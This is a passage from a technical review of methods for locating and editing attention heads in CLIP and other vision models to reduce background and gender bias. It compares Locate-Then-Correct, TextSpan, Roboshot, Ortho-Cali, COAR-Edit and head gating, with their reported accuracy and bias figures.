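Their ranking uses concept vectors, directions that stand for a concept such as "female" or "nurse". The team made each vector by averaging CLIP's text vectors for five phrases, such as "Woman" and "Female person" for "female", whereas researchers usually train a classifier on labelled images. For each head and profession, the team averaged the head's contributions over all images of that profession, then computed the cosine similarity between this average and the vectors for the profession and each demographic.

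To be chosen, a head had to meet two conditions for at least one profession. Its similarity to one demographic group had to exceed its similarity to any other group by a set margin, which excludes heads that respond equally to every group. Its similarity to the profession also had to exceed a minimum. Separately, the team added the professions and demographic groups to TextSpan's pool of descriptions and checked whether a demographic group appeared among a head's top 20.

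To measure bias, the team used Cramér's V. For the photographs of one profession, one counts how often each gender receives each predicted label. The chi-squared statistic χ² measures how far these counts are from what one would see if gender and prediction were unrelated, and

V = √( χ² / (N · (min(G, K) − 1)) )

where N is the number of images, G the number of groups and K the number of predicted classes. V is 0 if men and women receive the same distribution of labels and 1 if the association is as strong as possible.

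The procedure selected four gender heads, all in the last three layers. The team mean-ablated them and compared the result with that of ablating ten random sets of four heads from the same layers.

| | Accuracy | Cramér's V for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four gender heads ablated | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads ablated (mean ± standard deviation) | 64.16% ± 0.27 | 0.381 ± 0.002 |

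V falls by 0.019, or 5% of its original value. This is well outside the range of the random sets, but nearly all of the measured association between gender and prediction remains. The accuracy gain of 0.42 percentage points is about 107 more correct answers among 25,416 images.

Even these figures may be optimistic, because the team chose the two thresholds using the same images on which it reports the result. It tried 2,400 combinations and kept the one that gave the lowest V without reducing accuracy. The random sets were not tuned this way. Yasser and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity but say that the search chose thresholds rather than individual heads. That limits the problem but doesn't remove it, since different thresholds select different heads. Testing the chosen heads on new photographs would be more convincing.

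The global V of 0.381 is also hard to interpret. It can't be an average over professions, because only nurses (0.450) and doctors (0.399) exceed it. It probably comes from a single table of all images, in which case even a perfect classifier would have a V above 0, because the share of men differs between professions. The photographs of craftsmen, for instance, show 598 men and 158 women.

The effect is easier to see within a profession. The intact model recognised 37.2% of male doctors but only 13.4% of female doctors, and it labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses. After the ablation, it recognised 29.6% of female doctors and labelled 55.3% as nurses, while the results for male doctors hardly changed. However, accuracy on actual nurses fell by 5.4 points. Of the 19 professions with a significant gender bias, 11 improved, seven got worse and one stayed the same. Yasser and colleagues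 therefore treat ablation as a way to diagnose bias rather than remove it.

For age, the same procedure selected three heads, and removing them lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222. The largest age difference was among guards, where the model recognised 89.3% of the young people and 44.8% of the older ones. Removing the heads left the figure for older guards unchanged and slightly raised V for guards. Age may be spread across many heads, or the text-based ranking may be poor at finding it. The older group contains only 29 guards, so its percentages are imprecise.

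### Why a label doesn't identify the source of errors

TextSpan ranks descriptions by how much a head's contribution c varies along each description's text direction. CLIP's choice between waterbird and landbird depends instead on the inner product of c with the difference between the two class vectors, δ = t(waterbird) − t(landbird).

Suppose a head contributes +u for every image with water and −u for every image with land. It encodes the background perfectly, and TextSpan would give it mostly landscape descriptions. But its effect on the logit difference is +δ·u over water and −δ·u over land. If u is perpendicular to δ, both are zero, and removing the head's direct contribution changes no answer. The same head could cause errors with other class names, because δ would be different. A head labeled "Animals", for example, may also contribute to background errors through a part of its output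 that the top descriptions don't cover.

This mismatch occurred in the gender audit. All four heads met the same criteria, but one head in the last layer produced most of the effect. Ablating it lowered V for doctors from 0.399 to 0.237. Ablating either of two others lowered V by about 0.04, and ablating the fourth raised it by 0.003. For craftsmen, ablating the same last-layer head lowered V by 0.053, while ablating any of the others lowered it by no more than 0.007. The ranking identified heads that align with gender, but ablation was needed to find which of them had much influence on the predictions.

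Yeo and colleagues add that TextSpan's descriptions don't distinguish a head that encodes the background from one that associates the background with a kind of bird. Removing the first type of head erases information that other tasks may need, while the second is closer to the mistake itself. Telling them apart requires evidence about which heads push CLIP towards the wrong answer on particular images.

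## Can heads be chosen by comparing correct and wrong predictions?

Yeo and colleagues based their method, Locate-Then-Correct, on the idea that heads that cause errors should stand out on the images CLIP gets wrong. The method compares each head's behaviour on wrongly and correctly classified images, so nobody has to describe the heads first. It then removes the heads that seem to cause errors and, in a separate edit, strengthens those that seem to recognise the bird.

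### How the method finds heads

On Waterbirds, the search has five steps.

1. For each image, compute how much every head contributes to the logit difference between the two classes.
2. Give the head with the largest contribution a score of 1 and every other head a score of 0.
3. Keep only the groups where the bird and the background disagree (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water), and separate the images that CLIP gets wrong from those it gets right.
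4. For each head, compute W, the share of wrong images on which it came top, and C, the share of correct images on which it came top.
5. Call a head spurious if W − C is greater than a threshold γ, and call it a class head if C − W is greater than γ. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of heads that came top at least once.

The third step matters because the two kinds of head can't be told apart using images where the bird matches its background. On a waterbird over water, a head that responds to the water and a head that responds to the bill both push CLIP towards "waterbird". On a landbird over water, they push in opposite directions. If CLIP gets that image wrong, the background probably outweighed the bird.

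The paper is unclear about the first step for images that CLIP misclassifies. In one place it measures the heads' contributions to the predicted class, and in another to the true class. Only the predicted class fits the purpose, because the head that contributes most to it did the most to cause the error, while the head that contributes most to the true class did the most to prevent it.

Keeping only the top head for each image makes the list short. In ViT-L/14, the search returns a single spurious head. But a head that comes second on every image scores zero, however much it contributes. Yeo and colleagues didn't tune the threshold, and they name their head selection method as the work's main limitation.

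### An example with three heads

Suppose CLIP gets ten mismatched images wrong and ten right, and only three heads ever come top. The numbers are invented.

| Head | Top on wrong images (W) | Top on correct images (C) | W − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | +60 points |
| B | 10% | 60% | −50 points |
| C | 20% | 30% | −10 points |

Three heads ranked first at least once, so the threshold γ is 1/3, or about 33 points. Head A is spurious and head B is a class head. Head C ranks first slightly more often on correct images, but the difference is below the threshold, so the method classifies it as neither. With a threshold of zero, C would have counted as a class head because of one image.

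One of the misclassified images shows a landbird over water. Heads A, B and C contribute +0.04, −0.03 and +0.01 to the "waterbird" score minus the "landbird" score. The total is +0.02, so CLIP predicts "waterbird".

### Removing some heads and amplifying others

The first edit replaces each spurious head's term in the final sum with that term's average, which is called mean ablation. If head A's average is 0, the total for the landbird becomes −0.02 and CLIP answers correctly. Yeo and colleagues found no difference between mean and zero ablation.

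The second edit, which the paper calls knowledge injection, amplifies the class heads. Yeo and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to list visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds. Each difference gives a pair of phrases, one for each kind of bird. Subtracting one phrase's text vector from the other's, and scaling the result to length one, gives a direction u. The method then changes a class head's contribution z to

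z + (⟨z, u⟩ / ⟨u, u⟩)·u

This doubles the part of z that lies along u and leaves the rest unchanged. The edit can be made without knowing which bird is in the picture, because it enlarges that part without changing its sign. The method repeats this for every direction on the list. If two directions overlap, the second pass also amplifies part of what the first pass added.

If head B's entire contribution lies along one such direction, amplification changes it from −0.03 to −0.06. The total for the landbird is then −0.01 with amplification alone and −0.05 with both edits. Either edit alone would therefore correct this image, so a result that combines them is weak evidence of what removal does.

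### How much of the gain comes from removal?

Yeo and colleagues also tested the edits separately. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Ablation only | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Amplification only | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both edits | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both edits, random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

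Ablation alone gains 7 to 13 points, and amplification alone gains 18 to 28. Adding ablation to amplification brings another 6.0 points in ViT-B/16, but only 1.7 in ViT-L/14 and 1.6 in ViT-H/14. Most of the gain therefore comes from strengthening heads that already recognise birds.

Even the extra 1.6 or 1.7 points are uncertain. When Yeo and colleagues repeated the full method with three different lists of bird features, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points for ViT-L/14 and 5.5 for ViT-H/14. The average for ViT-H/14 was 66.7%, compared with 71.3% in the main results. The comparison between one edit and two presumably used the same list for both, which would make it more reliable than these standard deviations suggest, but the paper doesn't report it for other lists.

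Ablation alone still raised average accuracy by about 3 points in each model and helped the worst group. But overall it did no better than removing hand-picked location heads in the same paper's re-run of TextSpan. The two methods were about equal on ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14, and removing the hand-picked heads did 10 points better on ViT-L/14. This may be because Locate-Then-Correct removes just one head from that model. The main advantage of Locate-Then-Correct as a way of choosing heads to remove is that it takes less manual work.

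The control with random heads doesn't show whether the choice of heads matters for ablation. All three models did worse than without edits, so at least one of the edits is harmful when applied to the wrong heads. But the team used both ablation and amplification on the random heads, and amplifying a background head could cause most of the harm. Removing random heads can also help by itself. Gandelsman and colleagues' best random draw gained 10 points on ViT-L/14, more than the 7.3 that Locate-Then-Correct gained by removing its chosen head, although the number of heads and the baselines differ.

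The missing test is to ablate random heads from the same layers and amplify nothing, as Yasser and colleagues did in their gender audit.

### Editing heads or editing the whole vector

Other methods that need no training edit CLIP's final vectors instead of its heads. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduced Roboshot, which edits the image vector. It prompts a language model for the spurious and true differences between the classes and turns the answers into directions. It then subtracts the part of the image vector that lies along the spurious directions and doubles the part along those for the true differences.

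Adila and colleagues give an example in which removing a spurious direction corrects a prediction but also removes some useful evidence. An image of a landbird over water has the vector 0.7·water + 0.3·landbird, and CLIP classifies it as a waterbird. The spurious direction obtained from the language model is slightly off, at 0.9·water + 0.1·landbird. Removing the image vector's component along this direction leaves −0.02·water + 0.22·landbird, which CLIP classifies correctly. This removes nearly all of the background, along with about a quarter of the evidence for the bird.

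Roboshot gains more from removal than from amplification, the reverse of Locate-Then-Correct. On Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues found that removal alone raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 27.9% to 50.4%, while amplification alone raised it only to 30.2%. With ViT-L/14, removal raised it from 27.3% to 35.8% and amplification to 29.8%. On CelebA, where their CLIP models started with worst-group accuracy above 70%, amplification alone slightly lowered that accuracy.

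The re-run by Yeo and colleagues fits this pattern. Amplifying the whole image vector gave worst-group accuracies of 45.6%, 45.2% and 42.8% for the three models, no real improvement on the unedited models. With the same kind of text directions, amplifying only the class heads gave 67.3%, 72.9% and 69.7%. The text direction for a phrase such as "webbed feet" probably partly represents water, so doubling it in the whole vector also strengthens the background. The class heads contain less background information, so doubling the direction there is safer. Locating heads therefore seems more useful for deciding where to amplify than for deciding what to delete.

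Ortho-Cali, from *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023), edits the text vectors instead. It projects the class descriptions onto the space perpendicular to descriptions of the spurious cue, such as the two backgrounds. A few prompts can't describe a background completely, so the projection may miss part of it. The paper reports that projection alone doesn't help in some of its tests. Ortho-Cali therefore adds a calibration step, which takes pairs of prompts that should mean the same without the cue, such as a landbird with a water background and a landbird with a land background, and adjusts the projection to bring them closer together.

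The next table compares the worst-group accuracy of these methods on Waterbirds, using results from Yeo and colleagues' experiments. The methods in the last three rows involve training.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Roboshot | 57.5% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1% | 73.3% | 18.1% |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
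| JTT | 72.3% | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.2% | 83.7% | 87.5% |
| JTT with Locate-Then-Correct | 86.4% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

A contrastive adapter is a small network trained on CLIP's image vectors without changing CLIP. Just Train Twice (JTT) normally trains one model to find difficult examples, then trains a second model on data where those examples appear more often. Yeo and colleagues skipped the first stage. They used CLIP's own predictions to find the mismatched groups and repeated the images in those groups 90 to 100 times.

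The adapter beats Locate-Then-Correct by 9 to 16 points, so anyone who can train a small network on labelled data has a better option than editing heads alone. Training and editing can also be combined. Editing CLIP's heads after JTT training raised worst-group accuracy by 14.1, 8.0 and 3.4 points. The paper doesn't separate the effects of ablation and amplification in this combination.

### The claim of a gain above 50%

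In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Yeo and colleagues claim a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over baselines that involve no training. The 2026 version for the machine-learning conference ICML, retitled *Locate then Correct*, repeats the claim in its abstract. Neither abstract specifies which comparison the claim is based on, and several would fit the results in the 2025 paper.

| Possible comparison | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
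|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gain over unedited CLIP | 47% | 68% | 42% |
| Gain over the best other method without training | 5.2 points | 1.3 points | 10.6 points |
| Gain over Ortho-Cali | 5.2 points | 1.3 points | 53.2 points |

The abstract's figure most plausibly comes from the relative gain over unedited CLIP, which averages about 52%. Locate-Then-Correct leads another method by more than 50 percentage points only once, against Ortho-Cali on ViT-H/14, where Ortho-Cali made CLIP far worse. Its margin over the strongest alternative for each model is between 1 and 11 points, so a reader who takes the abstract to mean that it beats other debiasing methods by half will greatly overestimate it.

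### Which labels the search needs

The search requires a bird label for each image to separate correct predictions from wrong ones, and a background label to find the mismatched groups. Yeo and colleagues take both labels from what they call a validation set. It has 4,795 images, 240 of them mismatched, the same counts as the Waterbirds training set. The method changes no weights, but it isn't zero-shot in the usual sense because it uses these labels.

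CLIP can predict the background labels, but the bird labels still had to come from people. With predicted backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 75.5% for ViT-L/14 and 73.7% for ViT-H/14, slightly higher than with the true labels. For ViT-B/16, it fell from 73.3% to 61.8%, lower than with Ortho-Cali or the hand-picked location heads.

The number of labelled images the search needs also depends on the model. Yeo and colleagues say that as little as 20% of the labels can be enough, which would be 48 mismatched images. That holds for ViT-L/14, but ViT-B/16 reached its best results only with most of the images. In ViT-B/16, the main class head also ranks first on many misclassified images, so the difference between W and C is small and harder to estimate.

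When the team ran the search on the full dataset instead of only the mismatched groups, the worst-group accuracy of ViT-B/16 after editing was 15%, compared with 73.3% for the normal search and 49.7% for unedited CLIP. Most images in the full dataset have a matching background, and on those a background head can rank highest on correct predictions. The search misidentified background heads as class heads, and the second edit amplified them. For ViT-L/14, the search returned the same heads as before, and ViT-H/14 lost only 2 points. A practitioner can't know in advance how a given model will be affected, so a method that amplifies heads should be checked on labelled groups before use.

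### Animals in unusual habitats

On the hard photographs of CounterAnimal, Locate-Then-Correct raised accuracy from 54.8% to 55.2% for ViT-B/16, from 66.1% to 66.3% for ViT-L/14 and from 72.7% to 73.8% for ViT-H/14. With 5,926 photographs, that is roughly 24, 12 and 65 more correct answers. The gains are small, but Roboshot, Ortho-Cali and removing hand-picked location heads all lowered accuracy. This suggests that removing very few heads avoids much of the loss of accuracy.

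Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads found on Waterbirds instead of searching again. Amplification was harder to transfer because it needs a pair of classes to contrast, and here CLIP chooses among 1,000. For each animal, they found the class that CLIP most often confuses it with, such as the arctic fox for the polar bear. They then took CLIP's first guess, looked up the class paired with it and amplified the features that distinguish the two.

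This procedure may help for reasons unrelated to habitat. *Concept Regions Matter* attributes CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal partly to confusion between similar classes, and amplifying what separates a polar bear from an arctic fox addresses that confusion. Yeo and colleagues don't report ablation alone on this dataset, so the gains are not evidence that removing a background head helps on real photographs.

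### Gender and occupation

For gender bias, the team chose heads using 25 of the 177 occupations and tested on the other 152. The table gives the average difference in accuracy between the genders, where lower is better. The first number covers all occupations, and the number in brackets covers the ten where the unedited model had the largest difference.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
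| Unedited | 16.3 (74.0) | 12.9 (54.7) | 15.2 (67.7) |
| Ablation only | 10.9 (43.9) | 10.7 (43.7) | 12.4 (59.5) |
| Amplification only | 10.7 (18.2) | 10.3 (24.8) | 10.6 (30.3) |
| Both edits | 9.4 (10.0) | 9.8 (18.0) | 10.1 (27.4) |
| Both edits, random heads | 12.2 (30.5) | 14.6 (35.3) | 15.0 (33.4) |

The large reductions for the ten worst occupations are a poor guide to how well the heads were chosen. Editing random heads also cut the differences for these occupations by a third or more, and did better than ablating the chosen heads. These occupations had the most extreme differences in the unedited model, so almost any change to the predictions tends to shrink them. Across all occupations, random edits had little effect on ViT-H/14 and made ViT-L/14 worse, while ablating the chosen heads helped in every model.

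Ablation accounts for more of the improvement here than on Waterbirds. Across all occupations, it helps about as much as amplification in the two smaller models. Ortho-Cali does slightly better than the full method in the two larger models, at 9.2 and 9.4. Roboshot makes the average difference worse in all three models, and Yeo and colleagues suspect that the language model's safeguards stopped it from naming gender as a spurious cue.

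Another test used ablation without amplification. The team searched FairFace for faces matching words such as "evil" or "smart" and measured MaxSkew, the over-representation of one gender among the top 1,000 results. Removing the gender heads lowered MaxSkew from 31.3 to 16.8 for ViT-B/16, from 30.1 to 26.2 for ViT-L/14 and from 13.3 to 12.0 for ViT-H/14. The heads had been chosen using the occupation images, so the effect carries over to different pictures and a different task. The paper does not report a control for this test in which random heads were removed.

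The audit by Yasser and colleagues, which used a quite different search, also independently supports the choice of head. Locate-Then-Correct finds that the main gender head in ViT-L/14 is head 4 of the last layer, and the same head produced most of the effect in the audit. However, Yasser and colleagues warn that removing a head that favours one group can shift predictions towards another and leave the model biased in a new direction.

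### Heads that link the background to the bird

Yeo and colleagues tested whether some heads link the background to a kind of bird without encoding the background itself. They asked CLIP to name the background instead of the bird and searched for the heads that contributed most to correct answers. In all three models, the top head differed from the one that caused errors in naming birds.

| Model | Top head for errors about birds | Top head for naming the background |
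|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Layer 10, head 10 | Layer 11, head 6 |
| ViT-L/14 | Layer 23, head 14 | Layer 22, head 2 |
| ViT-H/14 | Layer 30, head 11 | Layer 28, head 11 |

When the team then removed the background heads, CLIP became much worse at naming the background. Removing the heads behind the errors had a far smaller effect. In a harder test, CLIP had to name the bird and the background together, as in "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Removing the heads behind the errors again reduced accuracy only slightly. Yeo and colleagues conclude that these heads encode the association between background and bird, and that CLIP doesn't need them to recognise either one.

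They also measured which words in a caption of each image best matched the heads' output. The top words for the background head in ViT-L/14 were "forest", "bamboo" and "beach". For the class head, they were mostly bird names, such as "tern" and "warbler". The head behind the errors had a mixture, with "beak" and "gull" alongside "bamboo" and "lake".

TextSpan would not reliably find such heads. Its descriptions of the head in ViT-L/14 include "Majestic soaring birds" and "An image with dogs", so a person looking for location heads would leave it in place. Its descriptions of the corresponding heads in the other two models mention lakes, farmland and riverbanks, so a person would remove them, but would also remove many heads that only detect scenery.

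The ablation results may have a simpler explanation, because a head that encodes only scenery could look like an association head in both tests. It could cause errors about birds if its output happens to point along the difference between the two class descriptions. CLIP may still be able to name the background without it, because other heads also carry information about the background. The mixed caption words are evidence against this explanation for ViT-L/14. The evidence is weaker for ViT-H/14, where all ten of the top words describe scenery.

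The distinction does not hold for gender, where the heads that cause errors about occupations are the same ones that identify men and women. Yeo and colleagues suggest that this is because gender takes up less of the picture than a background does. Ablating these heads removes CLIP's information about gender along with the stereotype.

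## Can the effect of removal be estimated or learned from data?

TextSpan and Locate-Then-Correct choose heads by what they contribute to CLIP's final vector, so it only becomes clear whether removing those heads helps after they are removed. Researchers can instead choose components by switching them off and measuring what changes, but they can't test every combination. The 64 heads in the last four attention layers of ViT-L/14 alone have about 18 quintillion subsets.

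### Removing one head at a time

The simplest way to rank attention heads is to remove each one in turn and measure how well the model does without it. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for all 144 heads of a ViT-B version of Chinese-CLIP, a CLIP model for Chinese text. The task was text-to-image retrieval, in which the model ranks images by their similarity to a caption. Recall at k is the share of captions whose own image appears among the top k, and mean recall is the average of recall at 1, 5 and 10.

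The intact model had a mean recall of 79.9% on a validation set of 1,000 image-text pairs. The largest gain from removing a single head was to 81.1% and the largest loss was to 76.2%, both from heads in the last layer. In the paper's full results, removing any one of 63 heads raised mean recall. For 25 of them the gain was only 0.1 points, or about three extra hits across the three values of k, which could easily be noise.

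The team then removed all the individually harmful heads together. Mean recall rose from 79.9% to 82.5% on the validation set and from 81.1% to 82.6% on the test set.

Their edit is milder than ablation. It multiplies a head's attention to every image patch by 0.1, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one again. Most of the lost weight goes to the class token. If a head gave the class token 20% of its attention, the patches' share drops from 80% to 29%. But if it gave the class token only 1%, their share drops only from 99% to 91%. A small effect in this sweep may therefore mean either that the head doesn't matter or that the edit barely changed its attention.

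Testing heads by removing them one at a time can also miss some that attend to a spurious cue. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), removing a head that attends to annotations on chest X-rays had no measurable effect on the output.

### Searching for combinations

Lin and colleagues also searched for sets of heads directly, in two ways. Both use a small set of image-text pairs, usually 1,000.

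The first is a genetic algorithm. It represents each candidate as a list of 144 ones and zeros, where a one means that the head is suppressed. It scores a population of such lists, combines the better ones, flips some entries at random and repeats this for up to 100 generations. The score of a list is

F = (1/N) Σ (similarity of caption i to its own image − similarity of caption i to the closest wrong image)

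The "closest wrong image" comes from a short list of images that the original model confused with the right one, plus some random images that change every generation.

The second method gives each head its own suppression factor, β = sigmoid(5α), and trains α by gradient descent with CLIP's usual training objective. Every β starts close to 1, which leaves the head intact, and can fall towards 0. The factor of 5 makes the sigmoid steep, so training tends to push β towards 0 or 1.

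The table gives mean recall for text-to-image retrieval on the test set of COCO-CN, a collection of photographs with Chinese captions.

| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact Chinese-CLIP | 81.1% | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| All individually harmful heads suppressed | 82.6% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Genetic search | 83.8% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Gradient search | 84.3% | 85.3% | 88.0% |

Searching over combinations of heads works better than the simple sweep in every model. The genetic search typically suppresses between 28% and 40% of all heads, far more than the single head that Locate-Then-Correct removes from ViT-L/14. For the English ViT-B, the gradient search took two minutes on eight graphics cards, compared with 30 minutes for the genetic search.

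These gains are not evidence about spurious cues, because a head can lower average performance without being related to one. Lin and colleagues suspect that the harmful heads encode such cues, among other things, but the retrieval tests can't check this because they have no groups in which the cue and the label disagree. Captions also often mention the background, so a head that detects water helps to find the right photograph of a duck on a lake. Their ImageNet test, where the genetic search raised the zero-shot accuracy of the English ViT-B from 68.12% to 69.17%, also lacks such groups.

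### Estimating effects from random removals

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces COAR (component attribution via regression), a method that removes many components at once and then estimates how much each one mattered. It produces a separate set of scores for each image.

1. Choose a random subset of the components, containing a fixed fraction of them, and set their weights to zero.
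2. Run the image through the damaged network and record the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. A positive margin means a correct answer.
3. Repeat this for many random subsets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of components that were kept.

Let k(j) be 1 if component j is kept and 0 if it is removed. The regression finds the constant b and the weights w(j) that make the squared errors of this formula as small as possible:

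margin ≈ b + Σ w(j)·k(j)

Removing component j changes the predicted margin by −w(j). A component with a negative weight pushes the network towards a wrong answer on this image, so removing it should help. The predicted effect of removing several components is the sum of their individual effects.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on three image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes.

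| Model and data | Components | Removed each time | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

Each subset costs one forward pass per image. Scoring 20 images with 100,000 subsets would therefore take two million passes.

To measure accuracy, the team removed new random subsets of components and compared the true margins with the predicted ones. The average correlation was 0.74 for ResNet-18 and 0.65 for ResNet-50, where scores from removing filters one at a time reached only 0.34. A correlation of 0.65 means that the formula accounts for roughly 40% of the variation between subsets, which is useful for ranking components, though a single prediction can be far off.

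COAR doesn't necessarily take more compute than a complete sweep. Removing the filters of ResNet-50 one at a time takes 22,720 passes per image. With 20,000 subsets, a fifth of the original number, COAR still made better predictions than the sweep.

None of these experiments used whole attention heads as components. CLIP ViT-L/14 has only 384 heads, so a regression over heads would have far fewer weights to estimate. However, removing 5% of the heads might disturb the network more than removing 5% of the rows.

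### A worked example with a backup

In a hypothetical example, a network has three components and the image shows a waterbird on land. Components A and B both detect land. Either one alone lowers the margin by 2, and having both lowers it no further. Component C detects the bird's shape and raises the margin by 1. With only three components, one can try all eight subsets.

| Removed | True margin | Predicted margin |
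|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1.5 |
| A | −1 | −0.5 |
| B | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | −2 | −2.5 |
| A and B | +1 | +0.5 |
| A and C | −2 | −1.5 |
| B and C | −2 | −1.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | −0.5 |

The regression gives b = −0.5, w(A) = −1, w(B) = −1 and w(C) = +1. Removing one component at a time would show no effect for A or B, because either one is enough to keep the answer wrong. The regression gives both a negative weight and correctly predicts that removing them together fixes the answer. None of its predictions is exact, because a sum of separate weights can't represent this redundancy.

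This advantage shrinks when each run removes only a few components. If every component has a 5% chance of being removed, B is nearly always present when A is missing. The weight of A is then −0.1 instead of −1, so the regression needs many more runs to distinguish it from zero. Removing a larger fraction would reveal more backups but leave a network that no longer resembles the original. Shah and colleagues used 5% and 10% because removing 15% of the filters caused a large drop in the accuracy of their ResNets.

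### From estimates to edits

COAR-Edit uses these weights to decide what to remove. It takes a few target images that the model should handle better and a few reference images whose results should stay the same. For each component, it compares the average weight on the target images, μ(T), with the average on the reference images, μ(R):

τ = (μ(T) − μ(R)) / √( σ²(T)/n(T) + σ²(R)/n(R) )

Here σ² is the variance of the weights within each set of images, and n is the number of images. This is the two-sample t-test statistic. COAR-Edit then removes the components with the most negative τ.

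Shah and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50 models trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds and CelebA. They also applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 after they had added a misleading cue, a blue square, to half of the airplane pictures. Finally, they applied it to CLIP ViT-B/16, which text placed on photographs of household objects can mislead.

| Cue | Removed | Accuracy on affected images | Effect elsewhere |
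|---|---|---|---|
| Background (Waterbirds) | 210 of 22,720 filters | 64% → 83% in the worst group | No loss in average accuracy |
| Gender (CelebA) | 26 of 22,720 filters | 47% → 85% in the worst group | Average over the groups rises from 84% to 90%, but test accuracy falls by about 5 points |
| Blue square | 25 filters, about 1% | 37% → 84% | Change of at most 1 point |
| Added text | 300 of 82,944 rows | 51% → 89% | No loss on images without text |

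In the last test, the team chose the rows using text they had added digitally. The edit also worked on photographs with real text, raising accuracy from 54% to 86%.

The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are larger than most of those from removing heads in CLIP, but it is less clear what caused them. The target images on Waterbirds were waterbirds on land, and the reference images came from the other groups, which include landbirds. A filter that pushes every image towards "landbird" lowers the margin on the target images and raises it on landbirds, so its τ is strongly negative and COAR-Edit removes it. The formula therefore tends to select filters whose removal shifts the decision threshold, even if they don't respond to the background.

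The results on CelebA fit this explanation. Blond men are the group the model classifies least accurately, and a general shift towards "blond" would raise accuracy on them while lowering it on the many people with dark hair. Shah and colleagues don't report how much of the gain would come from shifting the unedited model's scores by a constant, and they don't report a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen filters.

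The other two experiments avoid this problem by pairing each target image, which has the square or the text, with a reference image that is the same picture without it. A filter that merely favours one class has a similar weight on both images, so its τ stays near zero. The same design would be possible on Waterbirds, where the backgrounds can be swapped.

COAR-Edit needs some group labels, though fewer than most training methods. According to the main text, it uses 20 random training images from each group, but the appendix lists ten target and ten reference images for Waterbirds and 20 of each for CelebA. Both versions require knowing in advance which group the model does worst on. The team also chose the number of filters to remove by tracking worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires a class label and a cue label for every image in that set.

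### Learning to turn heads up and down

Training can also set the strength of each head. Wang and Kang (2024), in *Attention Head Purification*, used this for domain generalisation, where a model learns from images in several styles and is tested on a style it hasn't seen. They worked with CLIP ViT-B/16 and began by comparing ways of choosing heads to drop:

- **Random:** drop randomly chosen heads and average the results over three draws.
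- **Manual:** read the TextSpan descriptions and drop the heads that seem least likely to generalise.
- **Cross-validated:** leave CLIP unchanged, learn a probability of keeping each head from labelled images in the training styles, and drop the heads with the lowest probabilities.
- **Adapt and drop:** learn these probabilities while also fine-tuning the heads.

On OfficeHome, which has 65 object classes in four styles, dropping suitable attention heads raised accuracy on unseen styles. In the examples shown, the heads that cross-validation ranked lowest attended mainly to the background, while the highest-ranked head attended to the object.

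Their final method doesn't drop heads. It multiplies the output of each head h by a gate:

gate(h) = H · exp(g(h)) / Σ exp(g(i))

The g values are learned, H is the number of heads in the layer, and the sum runs over those heads. The gates in a layer always average 1, so lowering one head's gate raises others.

At the same time, the method adapts the heads by adding a small trained correction to the weights that produce their queries and values (the vectors that determine which parts of the image a head attends to and what it passes on). It trains both the gates and the corrections on labelled images. It also trains the gates with a second objective, which penalises differences between the distributions of image features from different styles.

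The table separates these parts. DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles.

| | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 82.4% | 57.7% |
| Gates only | 83.6% | 58.2% |
| Adapted heads only | 85.0% | 58.8% |
| Adapted heads, on/off gates | 85.4% | 57.7% |
| Adapted heads, gradual gates without the style penalty | 86.2% | 60.5% |
| Adapted heads, gradual gates with the style penalty | 87.0% | 61.1% |

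Gating alone adds 1.2 points on OfficeHome and 0.5 on DomainNet, about half as much as adapting the heads. Once the heads are adapted, gradual gates add another 2.0 points on OfficeHome and 2.3 on DomainNet. Most of this further gain doesn't depend on the style penalty, so the gates seem to help mainly by fitting the classification task rather than by finding heads that work the same way in every style.

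The on/off gates are the closest to removal. Compared with adapting the heads alone, they gain 0.4 points on OfficeHome but lose 1.1 on DomainNet. These results support changing the strength of heads, but offer little support for removing them. The gradual gates also strengthen some heads, so part of their gain may come from amplification, as it did in Locate-Then-Correct.

The full method improved accuracy most on TerraIncognita, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras at different locations, raising it from 33.8% to 59.7%. Backgrounds are an obvious spurious cue in such pictures, but Wang and Kang don't separate the effects of gating and adaptation on this dataset. They also report average accuracy, not worst-group accuracy.

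### When do the effects of single heads add up?

When a researcher edits only CLIP's final sum and keeps the normalisation fixed, the effects on the logit difference add up exactly.

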